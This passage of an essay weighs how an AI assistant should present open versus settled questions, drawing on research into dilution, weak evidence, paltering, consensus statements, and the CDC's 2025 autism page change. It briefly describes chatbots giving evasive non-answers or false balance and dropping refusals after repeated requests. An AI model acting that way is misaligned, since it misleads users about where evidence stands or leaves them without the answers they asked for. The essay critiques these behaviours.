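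Taking more care did not help. When participants expected to explain their judgments in an interview, the irrelevant details cut the distance from 0.62 points to 0.11. Participants seem to have tried harder to find meaning in them. One decided that a student who had never dated anyone for more than two months must be emotionally unstable and so likely to do badly. A user who has to justify a decision to a spouse or a boss may be in a similar position.

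Irrelevant details are an extreme case, because a caveat usually has some bearing on the question. In *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) tested relevant but minor points. American rules require drug advertisements to list common side effects along with severe ones. The researchers played a real advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta to 804 people. Half heard all 78 seconds, and the rest heard a version without the three seconds that mentioned nausea, dry mouth and constipation.

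People who heard the full list rated the side effects as less severe than the other group did, at 5.43 compared with 5.62 on a seven-point scale. They also remembered more of the serious side effects, so inattention does not explain the difference. In four more experiments, with printed material about other drugs, the difference was between 0.32 and 0.41 points. The pooled effect was 0.285 standard deviations, which is small but consistent.

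Sivanathan and Kakkar also argue that dilution makes drugs more attractive to consumers, but the evidence for this is weaker. In three of the experiments, the longer list had no direct effect on how attractive people found the drug, and the argument relies on an indirect statistical effect through the severity ratings.

The findings suggest that a developer who asks for more caveats as a precaution could end up with weaker warnings, because minor caveats can dilute a serious one. Suppose an assistant warns the worker that they could lose both their job and their savings if the company goes bankrupt, then adds that share prices fluctuate, dealing fees may apply and tax rules can change. Each addition is true and is a reason for caution, but together they may make the plan seem less dangerous than the bankruptcy warning alone would have.

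Emphasis seems to solve much of this problem. In one experiment, Sivanathan and Kakkar printed the major side effects in larger, bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary text. Severity ratings rose from 5.52 without emphasis to 5.84, almost the same as the 5.85 people gave when they saw only the major side effects. So an assistant can include minor points if it makes clear which points matter most.

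Psychologists disagree about why dilution happens. In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, Igou and Bless (2005) trace part of it to the expectation that speakers say only what is relevant, which leads people who hear a useless fact to assume it matters. Dilution disappeared in their experiment when participants had reason to question that expectation. If this is right, dilution and implicature have a common source, and an assistant could reduce both by labelling minor points as minor.

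Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, found evidence against a purely conversational explanation. They gave 185 people a summary of a criminal case and attributed the irrelevant details to the case file or a witness, so that participants would not assume the experimenter had picked those details for a reason. After reading that the defendant had threatened the victim, people became 7 to 9 points more confident of guilt on a 100-point scale. If they also read that he took long strides and wore bright clothes, their confidence did not change significantly. Participants may still have assumed that everything in a case summary is there for a reason, so the experiment weakens the conversational explanation without ruling it out.

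Shorter answers may lead readers to overrate the strong evidence that remains. In *A dilution effect without dilution*, Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments on a task with objectively correct answers. People judged a mixture of strong and useless evidence fairly accurately, but overrated strong evidence when they saw it alone. We can't tell whether the same was true in the drug experiments, because nobody knows the correct rating for a drug's side effects. Dilution is therefore a reason to rank caveats and cut the trivial ones, but not to leave out a serious doubt so that the conclusion sounds stronger.

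### When a feeble argument backfires

Extra material can also hurt the weaker side, because a weak argument for a claim sometimes makes people believe the claim less. This is called the weak evidence effect. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) describes an example from a 2011 paper by Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, who asked people how likely the Republicans were to win the House of Representatives in 2010. Some first read that a newspaper had endorsed a Republican candidate in Colorado. This is slight evidence for a Republican victory, but people given weak evidence of this kind tended to think the outcome less likely than people given none.

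This can be perfectly rational. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, model a listener who asks why the speaker chose this argument and not another. By Bayes' rule, the listener's belief in any state of the world, after hearing an argument, is proportional to two things multiplied together: how likely that state seemed beforehand, and how likely this speaker would be to choose that argument if the world were that way. The model's speaker picks arguments by a score:

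score = informativeness + β × persuasiveness

Here β measures how much the listener thinks the speaker wants to persuade. When β is zero, the listener takes the evidence at face value. When β is high, the listener expects the best argument available, so they take a weak one as a sign that the speaker had nothing better.

Barnett and colleagues tested this with a game in which two contestants see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, that are hidden from a judge. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks average more than 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides they average less. Each shows the judge one stick. Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. On its own, the stick weakly supports "longer". But if it is the longest of the five, the average is almost certainly below 5. Fewer than 3% of sets whose longest stick is 6 inches average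 above 5, assuming that the sticks are independent and every whole-inch length is equally likely.

The 723 participants first said which stick they would expect a contestant to show, then took the judge's role. Two-thirds expected the strongest stick. When they saw a weak one, their belief in the contestant's claim fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral, while belief among the rest stayed at 50.1. The researchers measured these expectations rather than assigning them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they were thinking.

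A true answer can also mislead for reasons other than the speaker's motives. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows mathematically that weak evidence for a claim can lower a purely rational observer's belief in it when researchers publish selectively. If a strong experiment would have been easy to run and publish, a reader who finds only a weak one has reason to suspect that the strong one failed.

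The weak evidence effect could therefore counteract false balance in some answers. Suppose an assistant says that the best argument for a link between MMR and autism is that some parents noticed symptoms soon after the vaccination, but adds that children get the vaccine at about the age when signs of autism appear anyway. A reader who believes this is the best argument can see that it is weak, and should become more confident that the vaccine is safe. The answer could give both sides equal space and still leave an accurate impression.

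This works only if the reader thinks the assistant has looked for the best case and can tell that the case is poor. "Some researchers have raised concerns" meets neither condition, because it leaves out the argument and lets the reader imagine a better one. An assistant that polishes the weaker case until it reads as well as the stronger one also hides the difference. A reader who thinks the assistant is neutral, with no wish to persuade, is close to the model's listener with β at zero, who takes the weak argument at face value. An assistant's reputation for neutrality could therefore prevent the reasoning that would have protected the user.

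The effect can also work against the side that is right. "Health agencies maintain that the vaccine is safe" is a weak defence of a claim supported by studies of more than a million children. A parent who assumes that the assistant would have mentioned such studies if they existed may conclude that officials have only their authority to rely on. Barnett and colleagues discuss related work on faint praise, in which listeners draw this kind of conclusion only when the source seems knowledgeable. Users who see an assistant as an expert will probably read more into what it leaves out.

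### Whether true statements can deceive

If a car often fails to start, and its owner answers a question about its condition by saying that it started perfectly in last week's frost, the buyer has good reason to feel cheated. Most people would not accept the defence that the owner deceived nobody because he said nothing false, and that buyers are responsible for the conclusions they draw. A developer might defend an assistant's answers to its readers in the same way.

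*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as actively using true statements to create a misleading impression. It distinguishes paltering from lying, which uses false statements, and from omission, which is passively leaving out something relevant. Across two pilot studies and six experiments, the researchers found that paltering was common in negotiations and that many negotiators preferred it to lying. According to the Los Angeles Times (2016), 52% of the experienced negotiators the researchers asked on a Harvard executive course admitted to paltering.

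In these studies, speakers who paltered tended to think about whether their words were true, while their targets thought about having been misled. In the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), Todd Rogers, a behavioural scientist, said that paltering "has the same effect as lying" while letting people feel less deceptive. A developer who defends a falsely balanced answer by checking each sentence for accuracy is judging it as the speaker would. Targets judged paltering especially harshly when it came in reply to a direct question, which is how users nearly always get their answers.

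The exact percentages deserve some caution because one of the five researchers, Francesca Gino, lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025 after the university concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers. She denies the misconduct. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* is a page where her colleagues can record who collected the data for each study of paltering. The main point, that true statements can create a false belief, does not depend on the exact percentages.

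Paltering also requires the speaker to know that the impression is false. An assistant that gives a balanced answer out of habit may not mean to mislead, so it might be unfair to call the answer deceptive. But the parent ends up with the same false belief either way. And a developer who has seen that a rule produces such answers and decides to keep it knows, as the owner of the car did, that they leave a false impression.

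False balance is closer to paltering than an evasive non-answer is, because the assistant actively presents material that suggests the opposing views are closely matched. An evasive non-answer is usually more like omission, but it becomes more like paltering when the assistant makes true remarks that sound like an answer, such as that autism is complex.

### Whether users learn to discount balance

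The most interesting defence of even treatment is that all this is true but users will adapt. Once they know that an assistant gives two sides to everything, they will stop inferring anything from that, just as nobody concludes that a defendant is innocent because the defence lawyer says so.

How much a balanced answer should shift a user towards thinking that a question is close depends on the share of close questions the assistant balances, divided by the share of lopsided ones it balances. If it balances everything, the ratio is 1, and the format gives the user no reason to think the question is close, but also no information about which side is stronger. A parent who already believed in a link between vaccines and autism would still believe in it after reading the answer.

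The ratio also implies that an occasional falsely balanced answer misleads a sensible user most when it comes from an assistant that is usually frank. Suppose an assistant gives a balanced answer to every close question but to only one lopsided question in twenty. A user who starts with even odds that a question is close should put the odds at 20 to 1 after a balanced answer. If the assistant gave balanced answers to half of all lopsided questions, the odds would be only 2 to 1.

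Users also probably wouldn't discount so neatly. In *Differential Bias*, Palomino, Potthast and colleagues (2022) showed 571 online workers pairs of short texts, each made up of four arguments, and asked which text was more one-sided. Some pairs were equally one-sided, so there were three possible answers. Workers without hints or training were right 38% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Those given an explanation and some practice were right 58% of the time. The task only required noticing how many arguments were on each side. To correct for false balance, a user has to judge how strong the arguments are, usually on an unfamiliar subject and with no other text for comparison.

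Telling users about the policy might help, as disclosure did with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's persuasive chatbot. But that chatbot pushed in one direction, so people knew which way to correct. Users who are told that an assistant always presents both sides still don't know which side is getting more space than it deserves.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could give people an assistant for several weeks, randomly assigning them to receive either balanced answers or answers with a weight-of-evidence statement. Half of each group would also read a plain description of how the assistant handles disputed subjects. Periodically, participants would ask about something unfamiliar, then estimate how far experts agree and how likely each answer is to be true. Another group would make the same estimates without any answer from the assistant.

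If users learn to discount balanced answers to lopsided questions, those answers should mislead them less as the weeks go by, or as soon as they read the description. Discounting alone would only bring them level with the people who got no answer. For the defence to succeed, their views would have to come close to those of the people who got the weight-of-evidence statement. They would also have to keep believing the assistant when a question really is close, such as whether executions deter murder, rather than dismiss every balanced answer as a formality.

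## Deciding whether a question is open or settled

A balanced answer is appropriate when a question is open, but it misleads readers when the question is settled. An assistant therefore has to decide which kind of question it has been asked before it writes anything, because good wording can't fix an answer based on the wrong choice.

Teachers face the same decision. Philosophers of education have argued for decades about which topics to teach "directively", aiming for pupils to accept a conclusion, and which to teach "nondirectively", setting out the arguments without endorsing any of them.

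### Three rival criteria

The behavioural criterion counts a question as open if people disagree about it. Anyone can check this with a survey, the teacher doesn't have to rule on the merits, and no parent can complain that the school has dismissed their view. In *Controversial Issues and the Curriculum* (1981), Robert Dearden objected that the criterion allows controversy to arise from ignorance. If enough people insisted that the Earth was flat, teachers would have to present its shape as an open question. People could also open a question by organising disagreement. The oil companies and trade associations that planned in 1998 to recruit sympathetic scientists could have used the criterion to open, without any new evidence, the question of what was warming the planet. And in a society where everyone approved of slavery, the criterion would count the rightness of slavery as settled.

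Under the political criterion, a teacher may take a side on a moral question only if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as equal rights and freedom of conscience, decide it. Those values decide whether racial discrimination is wrong, but not whether eating meat is, so the teacher should leave the second question to the pupils. The argument is that the state compels children to attend school and should not use that power to promote doctrines that reasonable citizens reject. In *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008), the philosopher Michael Hand objects that there may be decisive reasons for a moral claim that public values don't cover, and that teachers should not withhold it on that account. A more basic problem for an assistant is that the criterion cannot sort factual questions, such as what causes autism, because public values have no bearing on them.

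Dearden proposed the epistemic criterion, and Hand became its main defender. Under this criterion, a question is open if people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. Dearden used "reason" to mean the public knowledge, critical standards and methods of checking that people have developed by a given time, so a question's status can change. For example, the question of whether humans were warming the climate was much more open in 1990 than in 2002.

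Hand mainly argues that education should above all equip pupils to think rationally, which means basing their beliefs on evidence and argument. A teacher who presents a settled matter as open gives them the impression that evidence settles nothing. Hand thought this was common. According to Tes' *Some topics are not open to debate*, he complained that classroom guides stressed giving equal weight to conflicting views, with little thought about which subjects deserved it, so teachers were treating even bullying as controversial.

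An assistant needs something like the epistemic criterion, because a parent who asks about MMR wants to know what the evidence shows, and they can't learn that from how many people hold each view. Disagreement still matters to how much the assistant explains. If many people believe in a link to autism, it has more to explain, even though the answer stays the same.

### Objections to the epistemic criterion

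In *Revisited*, Hand (2026) still defends the criterion after years of criticism. Perhaps the most common worry is who decides what is contrary to reason. People who reject a conclusion rarely accept that they are being unreasonable, and an AI company is an unlikely judge. But the other criteria also need somebody to decide how much disagreement is enough, or what equal rights require in a hard case. An assistant that relies on evidence can at least name the studies so that users can check them.

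Cooling (2014), in *The Epistemic Criterion*, objected to making reason the sole test of what is controversial. The diversity of views in a classroom surely matters to how a teacher handles a subject. A class that includes the children of vaccine sceptics may need a more patient explanation, but there seems to be little reason to teach it a different conclusion.

Other critics dispute what a teacher should do after classifying a question. Warnick and Spencer Smith (2014), in *The Controversy Over Controversies*, ask for more flexibility and recommend "soft-directive" teaching, in which a teacher offers a view without insisting on it. Maughn Rollins Gregory, whose paper appears in Tes' *Research corner*, prefers a "procedurally directive" approach, which holds pupils to good standards of inquiry instead of steering them to a conclusion.

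Both suggestions carry over to assistants, though not equally well. The soft-directive approach fits argumentative restraint closely. Gregory's approach would suit a long conversation about the death penalty, but on its own it would fail the parent who asked whether a vaccine causes autism, because the parent would get a lesson in weighing studies instead of an answer.

In *When to Teach for Belief*, Tillson (2017) rejects two of Hand's key arguments and defends the criterion for "momentous propositions", roughly those that are very important to get right. A school needs some such limit because it cannot teach every truth, but an assistant seldom needs one because the user has already chosen the subject.

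The most radical objection comes from public reason liberals, who think public institutions should act only on grounds that all politically reasonable citizens could accept. They would apply the epistemic criterion only within those limits. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, replies that the concerns behind their view support an unrestricted criterion, and that the view either has absurd consequences or undermines itself in avoiding them. For an AI assistant, one absurd consequence might be having to stop reporting a scientific finding once enough otherwise reasonable people rejected it.

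### Two proposals made for AI

Stray, who argued against training assistants to have no effect on opinions, has proposed an alternative he calls "maximum equal approval". When a user asks about a controversial topic, the assistant should give an answer that equal percentages of people on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, and those percentages should be as high as possible. Developers could measure this by surveying both sides. Stray compares the idea to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

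The proposal works well on the death penalty. If an answer described supporters as merely vengeful, few of them would approve of it, and the survey would expose the slant. On the vaccine question, equal approval and accuracy can pull apart. The percentages here are invented:

| Answer to "Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?" | Approval among people who think the vaccine is safe | Approval among people who believe in a link |
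|---|---|---|
| "No", with the main studies | 90% | 15% |
| "No", with the main studies and a fair account of why some parents suspect a link | 85% | 45% |
| "Researchers disagree" | 55% | 55% |

Maximum equal approval selects "Researchers disagree", which is false. The middle answer is accurate, respectful to worried parents and more approved of overall, but it fails because the two sides approve of it at different rates. The rule compares percentages within each side, regardless of the side's size, so a belief held by one person in fifty would count as much as the opposing belief held by everyone else.

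Stray's wording allows a better outcome, because he asks people whether an answer fairly includes their view, and someone could agree that it does while disliking its verdict. If believers in a link between MMR and autism judged answers that generously, the middle answer might score evenly with both sides. Stray also limits the rule to controversial topics and calls it a default for when more specific knowledge is lacking. We have plenty of specific knowledge about MMR, so the rule arguably shouldn't apply, but an assistant would need some other test to recognize that.

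Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, start from the claim that no assistant can be truly neutral. Moderate views are themselves a political position, and taking no position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They therefore offer eight techniques for approximating neutrality, which have very different results on the vaccine question:

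| Technique | What it involves | Result for the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to respond | No information, but no false impression |
| Avoidance | Giving related information without answering | An evasive non-answer |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable viewpoints | A plain "no", if only one viewpoint counts as reasonable |
| Output transparency | Labelling a biased response as non-neutral | A correct "no" that may carry a warning of bias |
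| Uniform neutrality | Giving everyone much the same answer, whatever their background | The same answer in Texas and California, right or wrong |
| Reflective neutrality | Matching the assistant's leaning to the user's | Confirmation of whatever the parent's political side believes |
| System transparency | Disclosing the whole system's leanings | No change to the answer itself |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different leanings | An answer that depends on which system the parent uses |

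Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency. They don't list accuracy, though it might come under utility, which they define as giving users helpful and actionable information. They rate avoidance as useful, safe and fair, but not as clear or respectful of user agency. In their example, a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools and the assistant replies with the ages of the pupils, which few users would find useful.

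Chatbots also often abandon their refusals. For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave seven chatbots political quizzes, and nearly all of those that declined a question answered it after one or two more requests.

Reasonable pluralism is the most promising of the eight, but it depends on what "reasonable" means. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the philosopher John Rawls, from whom they take the idea, left the word vague, and they warn that the technique can lead to false balance. If "reasonable" means what Dearden meant, the technique gives one answer on MMR and several on the death penalty, but if it means "widely held", the technique gives two on MMR as well. So neither proposal can replace the decision about whether a question is open. Once an assistant has made that decision, Stray's survey is a good check on how it describes an open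 question, and uniform neutrality is a sensible rule for both open and settled questions.

Fisher and colleagues describe a decision tree for choosing between techniques, and give "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as a question that is hard to handle with it. Starting with the evidence makes that question much easier.

### Splitting facts from values

Many questions are partly open and partly settled, so the assistant should classify the parts instead of the topic. *Teaching about Terrorism* (2023) describes controversial issues as ones that facts alone cannot easily settle, and notes that people may argue from shared facts but different values. That suggests a procedure:

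1. Split the question into claims of fact and judgments of value.
2. Judge the evidence on each factual claim separately, including how much evidence there is.
3. Ask whether the people who disagree know the evidence well.
4. State the choice of values that remains.

The third step keeps a loud public argument from being mistaken for a scientific one. The philosopher Emily Robertson, whose work the U.S. Intellectual History Blog discusses, separates disputes among experts from disputes between experts and a large part of the public. The dispute over MMR and autism is the second kind, because the public argument is fierce but the research points to no link. Being informed means knowing the evidence on the specific question, so an eminent physicist's doubts about a vaccine count for little. A lone dissenter with new data can still matter a great deal, like the Finnish researcher who linked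 the Pandemrix vaccine to narcolepsy.

Some questions of value are settled because they have only one reasonable answer, such as whether bullying is wrong, or how Elon Musk's tweets compare with Hitler, which Gemini failed to answer. The assistant should therefore apply the epistemic criterion to the value parts of a question too, asking whether an informed person could reasonably hold the contrary view.

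On the savings question, only the worker can decide how much risk to bear, because that depends on their values, but the danger of relying on one company is a fact. The assistant should explain that danger before leaving the choice to the worker, because hardly anyone's tolerance for risk would make the plan a good one.

Facts and values cannot always be fully separated. Calling a punishment "cruel" both describes and condemns it, and choosing which facts to mention is partly a judgment about what matters. An assistant can reduce the problem by including the facts each side considers most important, and a survey like Stray's would help developers find any it had left out.

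### Working through the death penalty

"Should the death penalty be abolished?" contains several factual claims, and the evidence on them varies a great deal.

Deterrence gets the most attention. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed more than three decades of research in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012). It concluded that the studies could not show whether capital punishment lowers murder rates, raises them or leaves them unchanged, and recommended against using them to decide policy. The studies generally failed to account for the punishment murderers would otherwise receive, such as life without parole. They also relied on weak assumptions about how potential murderers perceive the risk of execution, and on unverifiable statistical assumptions.

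Newer research has not settled whether executions deter murder. Stephen Oliphant's 2022 study in *Criminology & Public Policy* compared American states that had halted executions with weighted combinations of other states, and found no evidence that the halt had led to more murders. This is some evidence against a large deterrent effect. But only a few states were suitable for the comparison, and murder rates vary for many other reasons, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

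People on both sides of the death penalty debate misuse inconclusive research. Some say it proves that executions save lives, and others say it proves that they don't, which treats a lack of good evidence as evidence of no effect. An assistant should correct both claims with the same firmness.

Other factual parts are clearer. Nobody seriously disputes that American courts have sentenced innocent people to death. The rate is less certain, but Samuel Gross and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at least 4% of people sentenced to death in the United States were innocent. Capital cases there generally cost more than cases in which prosecutors seek life imprisonment, though this may not be true in a country with fewer appeals.

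The remaining choice is about values, and it determines how much the facts matter. Someone who believes certain murderers deserve to die can support the death penalty even if it deters nobody, and someone who believes the state must never kill a prisoner can oppose it even if it deters many murders. Deterrence matters most to people between these positions, who also have to decide what to do when the effect is unknown. Some will think the chance of saving lives justifies executions, while others will think a government should have proof before it kills anyone. Reasonable, informed people take each of these views, so the question as a whole is open.

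### When an official body departs from the research

Relying on official bodies usually saves an assistant from having to judge the research itself, and it works well on most health questions. It stopped working for vaccines and autism on 19 November 2025. Until then, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had stated on its *Autism and Vaccines* page that studies had found no link. That day, the agency changed the page to assert that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based statement, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*.

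The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group, said he had personally told the CDC to make the change, according to Pharmacy Times' *CDC's Autism Statement Sparks New Concerns Over Vaccine Safety Messaging*. The agency's scientists had not announced a discovery. In AAFP's *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025), issued the day after the change, medical and patient organisations objected that more than 25 years of research had found no link between vaccines and autism. HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* noted that the same finding still appeared on other pages from the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration.

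The changed page kept its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk. In an April 2026 footnote, the CDC attributed the decision to keep it to an agreement with Bill Cassidy, chair of the Senate health committee. The agency revised the page again in July, and Cassidy then agreed to support the nominee for CDC director. But Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*, reported that the central claim remained. It was still there in early September. By then the CDC had removed the footnote about the agreement and added one stating that scientists had not identified the root causes of autism.

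In August, President Trump signed an order that aims to split MMR into three separate vaccines. The order came with no new scientific evidence, as *Trump signs order seeking to upend childhood vaccine schedule* (Alvarado, 2026) pointed out. According to *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026), Kennedy's own research programme had not produced evidence of a link between vaccines and autism either.

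An assistant that used the behavioural criterion, or deferred to the CDC, would have had to reopen the question in November 2025, but the epistemic criterion gives no reason to. An agency's statement is good evidence when its scientists reached it by reviewing the research, and it loses most of that value when a politician dictates it. So the assistant should ask what new evidence the agency has, who made the change, and whether comparable bodies agree. It should ask the same about a change it welcomes. If the CDC had reversed its position after a large new study, the assistant would have needed to take the reversal seriously, even if other agencies had not yet followed.

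The CDC's page treats MMR separately from the vaccines that babies get in their first year. On MMR, the agency acknowledges that major reviews found no association with autism, "with a high strength of evidence". It then objects that the studies are observational, that many have flaws, and that they could miss an effect in some vulnerable group of children. No study could rule out such an effect, so requiring one to do so would keep the question open for ever. Large studies can show that any effect would have to be very small or very rare. *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link* (Dolan, 2026) describes one that found no evidence that MMR before the age of two increases the risk of an autism diagnosis.

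The agency's argument is stronger for the other vaccines. It quotes a 2012 Institute of Medicine review that found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Researchers have studied MMR much more than most other vaccines, but a lack of studies on one vaccine is not a reason to suspect it. They have also studied ingredients, and a Danish study of 1.2 million children found no association between aluminium in vaccines and conditions such as autism. If a parent asks about vaccines in general, the assistant should explain that no good evidence points to a link and that the research on MMR is the most extensive.

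The assistant should also mention the CDC's position, since the parent may have read it. A model trained only on text written before November 2025 might claim that the CDC rules out a link, though this page no longer does. A model that searches the web might find the page and repeat it. Explaining what the studies found avoids both mistakes. Telling the parent to check with the CDC has also become doubtful advice. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many paediatricians no longer feel able to send families there, and that some are writing their own guidance.

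### What each mistake costs

If an assistant treats a settled question as open, a parent may delay a vaccination and a child may catch measles, or a worker may lose a pension that a plain warning would have saved. This mistake also helps people who manufacture doubt. Developers may not hear about it because the answer looks fair and the user is satisfied. Signs of it in an answer include unnamed "experts" who "question" a finding, the same caveats on claims with very different evidence, and wording that grows vaguer once politicians take up the subject.

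If an assistant treats an open question as settled, it presses one side of a moral or scientific dispute on everyone who asks. People with a reasonable opposing view may stop trusting it, even on subjects like vaccines, where listening would have benefited them. It may also dismiss a claim that turns out to be true, as some scientists were inclined to do with Pandemrix. This mistake tends to provoke complaints, mostly from one side. It is visible in a response when the assistant cites authorities without their evidence, or describes dissenters' motives instead of their arguments. Sometimes it becomes obvious only later, as when the Washington Post corrected its story about the origin of COVID-19.

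How sure an assistant should be before it calls a question settled depends on how much harm it would do by wrongly closing the question compared with wrongly leaving it open. Suppose the first mistake would be nine times as bad as the second. If p is the probability that the favoured answer is right, closing the question has an expected harm of 9 × (1 − p) and leaving it open has an expected harm of p, so closing is better only when p is above 90%. The evidence that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism easily meets that threshold, and would meet a much higher one. In February 2020, the evidence that COVID-19 had a natural origin did not meet it.

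## Writing an answer that states the evidence and leaves the choice to the user

After an assistant has worked out which parts of a question are open, it still has to state that judgment without pressing the user to act on it. Journalists faced the same problem when they stopped giving opposing sides equal space, and researchers have tested several of the alternatives to equal space.

### What a weight-of-evidence statement can do

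In Nieman Reports' *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting*, Sharon Dunwoody, a journalism researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, argued for weight-of-evidence statements, in which reporters say where most of the qualified scientists stand without having to judge the science themselves. She argued that reporters who quote two sides mean to suggest that the truth lies somewhere among the claims, but audiences conclude that nobody knows what is true.

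Dunwoody (2014), in *Let's change how we report truth in science journalism*, describes a test of the idea. Readers saw an online story about two theories of how the brain recognises faces, one crediting a specialised region and the other practice. Half the stories began by stating that most scientists favoured the specialised region, which was true at the time. People who read that statement were more likely to say that scientists held this view, and so more likely to hold it themselves. Kohl, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty*, apparently report the same experiment. They conclude cautiously that such statements can remove some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims create. This was an easy case, because few readers have strong feelings about face recognition.

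In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach (2015) showed 163 American adults a pie chart with the message that 90% of medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe, that 90% agree all parents should have to vaccinate their children, or both. Another 43 people saw no chart. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that there is scientific evidence that vaccines cause autism. The average was 2.15 with a chart and 3.07 without, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. Concern about the risks of vaccines was also lower among people who saw a chart, by 0.31 standard deviations.

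The sample was small, and participants answered immediately after seeing the chart. But participants gave almost the same estimates of how many scientists consider vaccines safe, whichever of the three versions they saw. An assistant can therefore report the safety finding and leave out whether the law should compel parents, a separate question that depends partly on values. Van der Linden and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on vaccine news, in which telling readers where scientists stood made the risk seem less uncertain.

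Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of how much experts agree, even when the consensus view appeared beside it. This happened whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. A weight-of-evidence statement afterwards prevented this drop, and some beliefs moved closer to the evidence.

This result and Koehler's can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Koehler found that people who saw opposing comments alongside the exact vote had a less clear sense of agreement than people who saw only the vote. Imundo and Rapp tested whether a statement helps people who have already read a contrarian. The statement helps, but a matched pair of quotations still undoes part of its effect.

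Koehler also found that the choice of quotations affects how much agreement readers perceive. In one of the film experiments, some participants read extracts from two typical reviews instead of the best and the worst. They rated agreement among the critics at 4.48 on average, compared with 3.63 for people who saw only the table of votes and 2.53 for people who read the two extremes. An assistant illustrating expert opinion would do better to describe what a typical expert thinks than to present a view from each extreme, though it should mention that outliers exist.

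Statements about expert consensus change what people believe about experts more reliably than they change people's own views. In Dan Kahan's reanalysis of a 2015 climate study by van der Linden and other researchers, people who had read a message about the scientific consensus did not differ significantly from a control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. This matters less for an assistant practising restraint than for a campaigner, because the assistant's job is to tell users accurately where the evidence stands. It is also a reason to describe the evidence itself, since a user may accept that experts agree and still want to know why.

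### Outnumbering a denier, or answering one

*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) describes three laboratory experiments on reducing the influence of science deniers when audiences hear them directly in broadcast debates. Nearly all of the 887 participants were students. They read about an invented disease, dysomeria, and a recommended vaccine against it, then watched a mock television discussion in which a denier demanded an impossible standard of safety and accused the health authorities of a conspiracy.

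Either three advocates of vaccination faced three deniers, or five advocates faced one. Outnumbering the deniers had no reliable effect, although about four in five participants could recall how many people were on each side. There was still no reliable effect in the third experiment, when every guest spoke.

Rebutting the denier worked much better than warning people about false balance. When an advocate rebutted the claims, people's attitudes to the vaccine, their confidence in it and their intention to get it fell less. In the two larger experiments, a rebuttal explained 6% to 15% of the variation in how far views moved, after accounting for the other factors. A short warning about false balance, which some participants read before the discussion, explained 0.3% to 4%, and its effect on general attitudes was no longer significant in the third experiment.

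A good reply to a worried parent's own concern will probably help more than a list of ten medical bodies that endorse the MMR vaccine. The parent may worry, for example, that the studies can't rule out every possible case.

### Reporters who settle a factual dispute

Political reporters often print two contradictory factual claims without saying which is true, even when they could look up the answer. Raymond Pingree, a communication researcher, studied how this affects readers. Ohio State University's *Passive News Reports May Lead Readers To Feel They Can't Find The* (2011) describes his experiment, in which 538 students read a fictional story about a health care bill. In the story, opponents claimed that the bill would cost far more than the official $200 million and that it duplicated Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Half the versions left both disputes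 unresolved, and the others gave facts showing who was right.

Afterwards the students rated how confident they were that they could find the truth about politics in general. Among students interested in health care, those who had read the unresolved version were less confident. Pingree speculated that such readers may stop following politics or become more tolerant of dishonest politicians. An assistant that treats every factual dispute as a matter of opinion could have the same effect on its users, who consult it repeatedly.

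Pingree, Brossard and McLeod (2014), in *Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs, news evaluations, information seeking*, tested whether readers resent a reporter who says which claims are true. According to the American Press Institute, 436 students read about a protest over labour and environmental issues, and half of them got three extra paragraphs assessing the competing claims. Those who read the extra paragraphs had more accurate beliefs afterwards, whatever their politics. They also rated the article as slightly fairer and more credible (5.64 out of 10, compared with 5.23) and better at meeting their need for information (4.45, compared with 3.80).

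The experiment with the reporter can't show how readers react when one side is entirely wrong, because the reporter's findings partly favoured each side. Stein and Meyersohn, in *Readers trust journalists less when they debunk rather than confirm claims*, found that debunking lowers trust even when the journalist is right. In the reporter experiment, students with little interest in the subject also felt less able to find the truth after reading the extra paragraphs. Perhaps they got more detail than they wanted, which would be a reason for an assistant to keep its first answer short.

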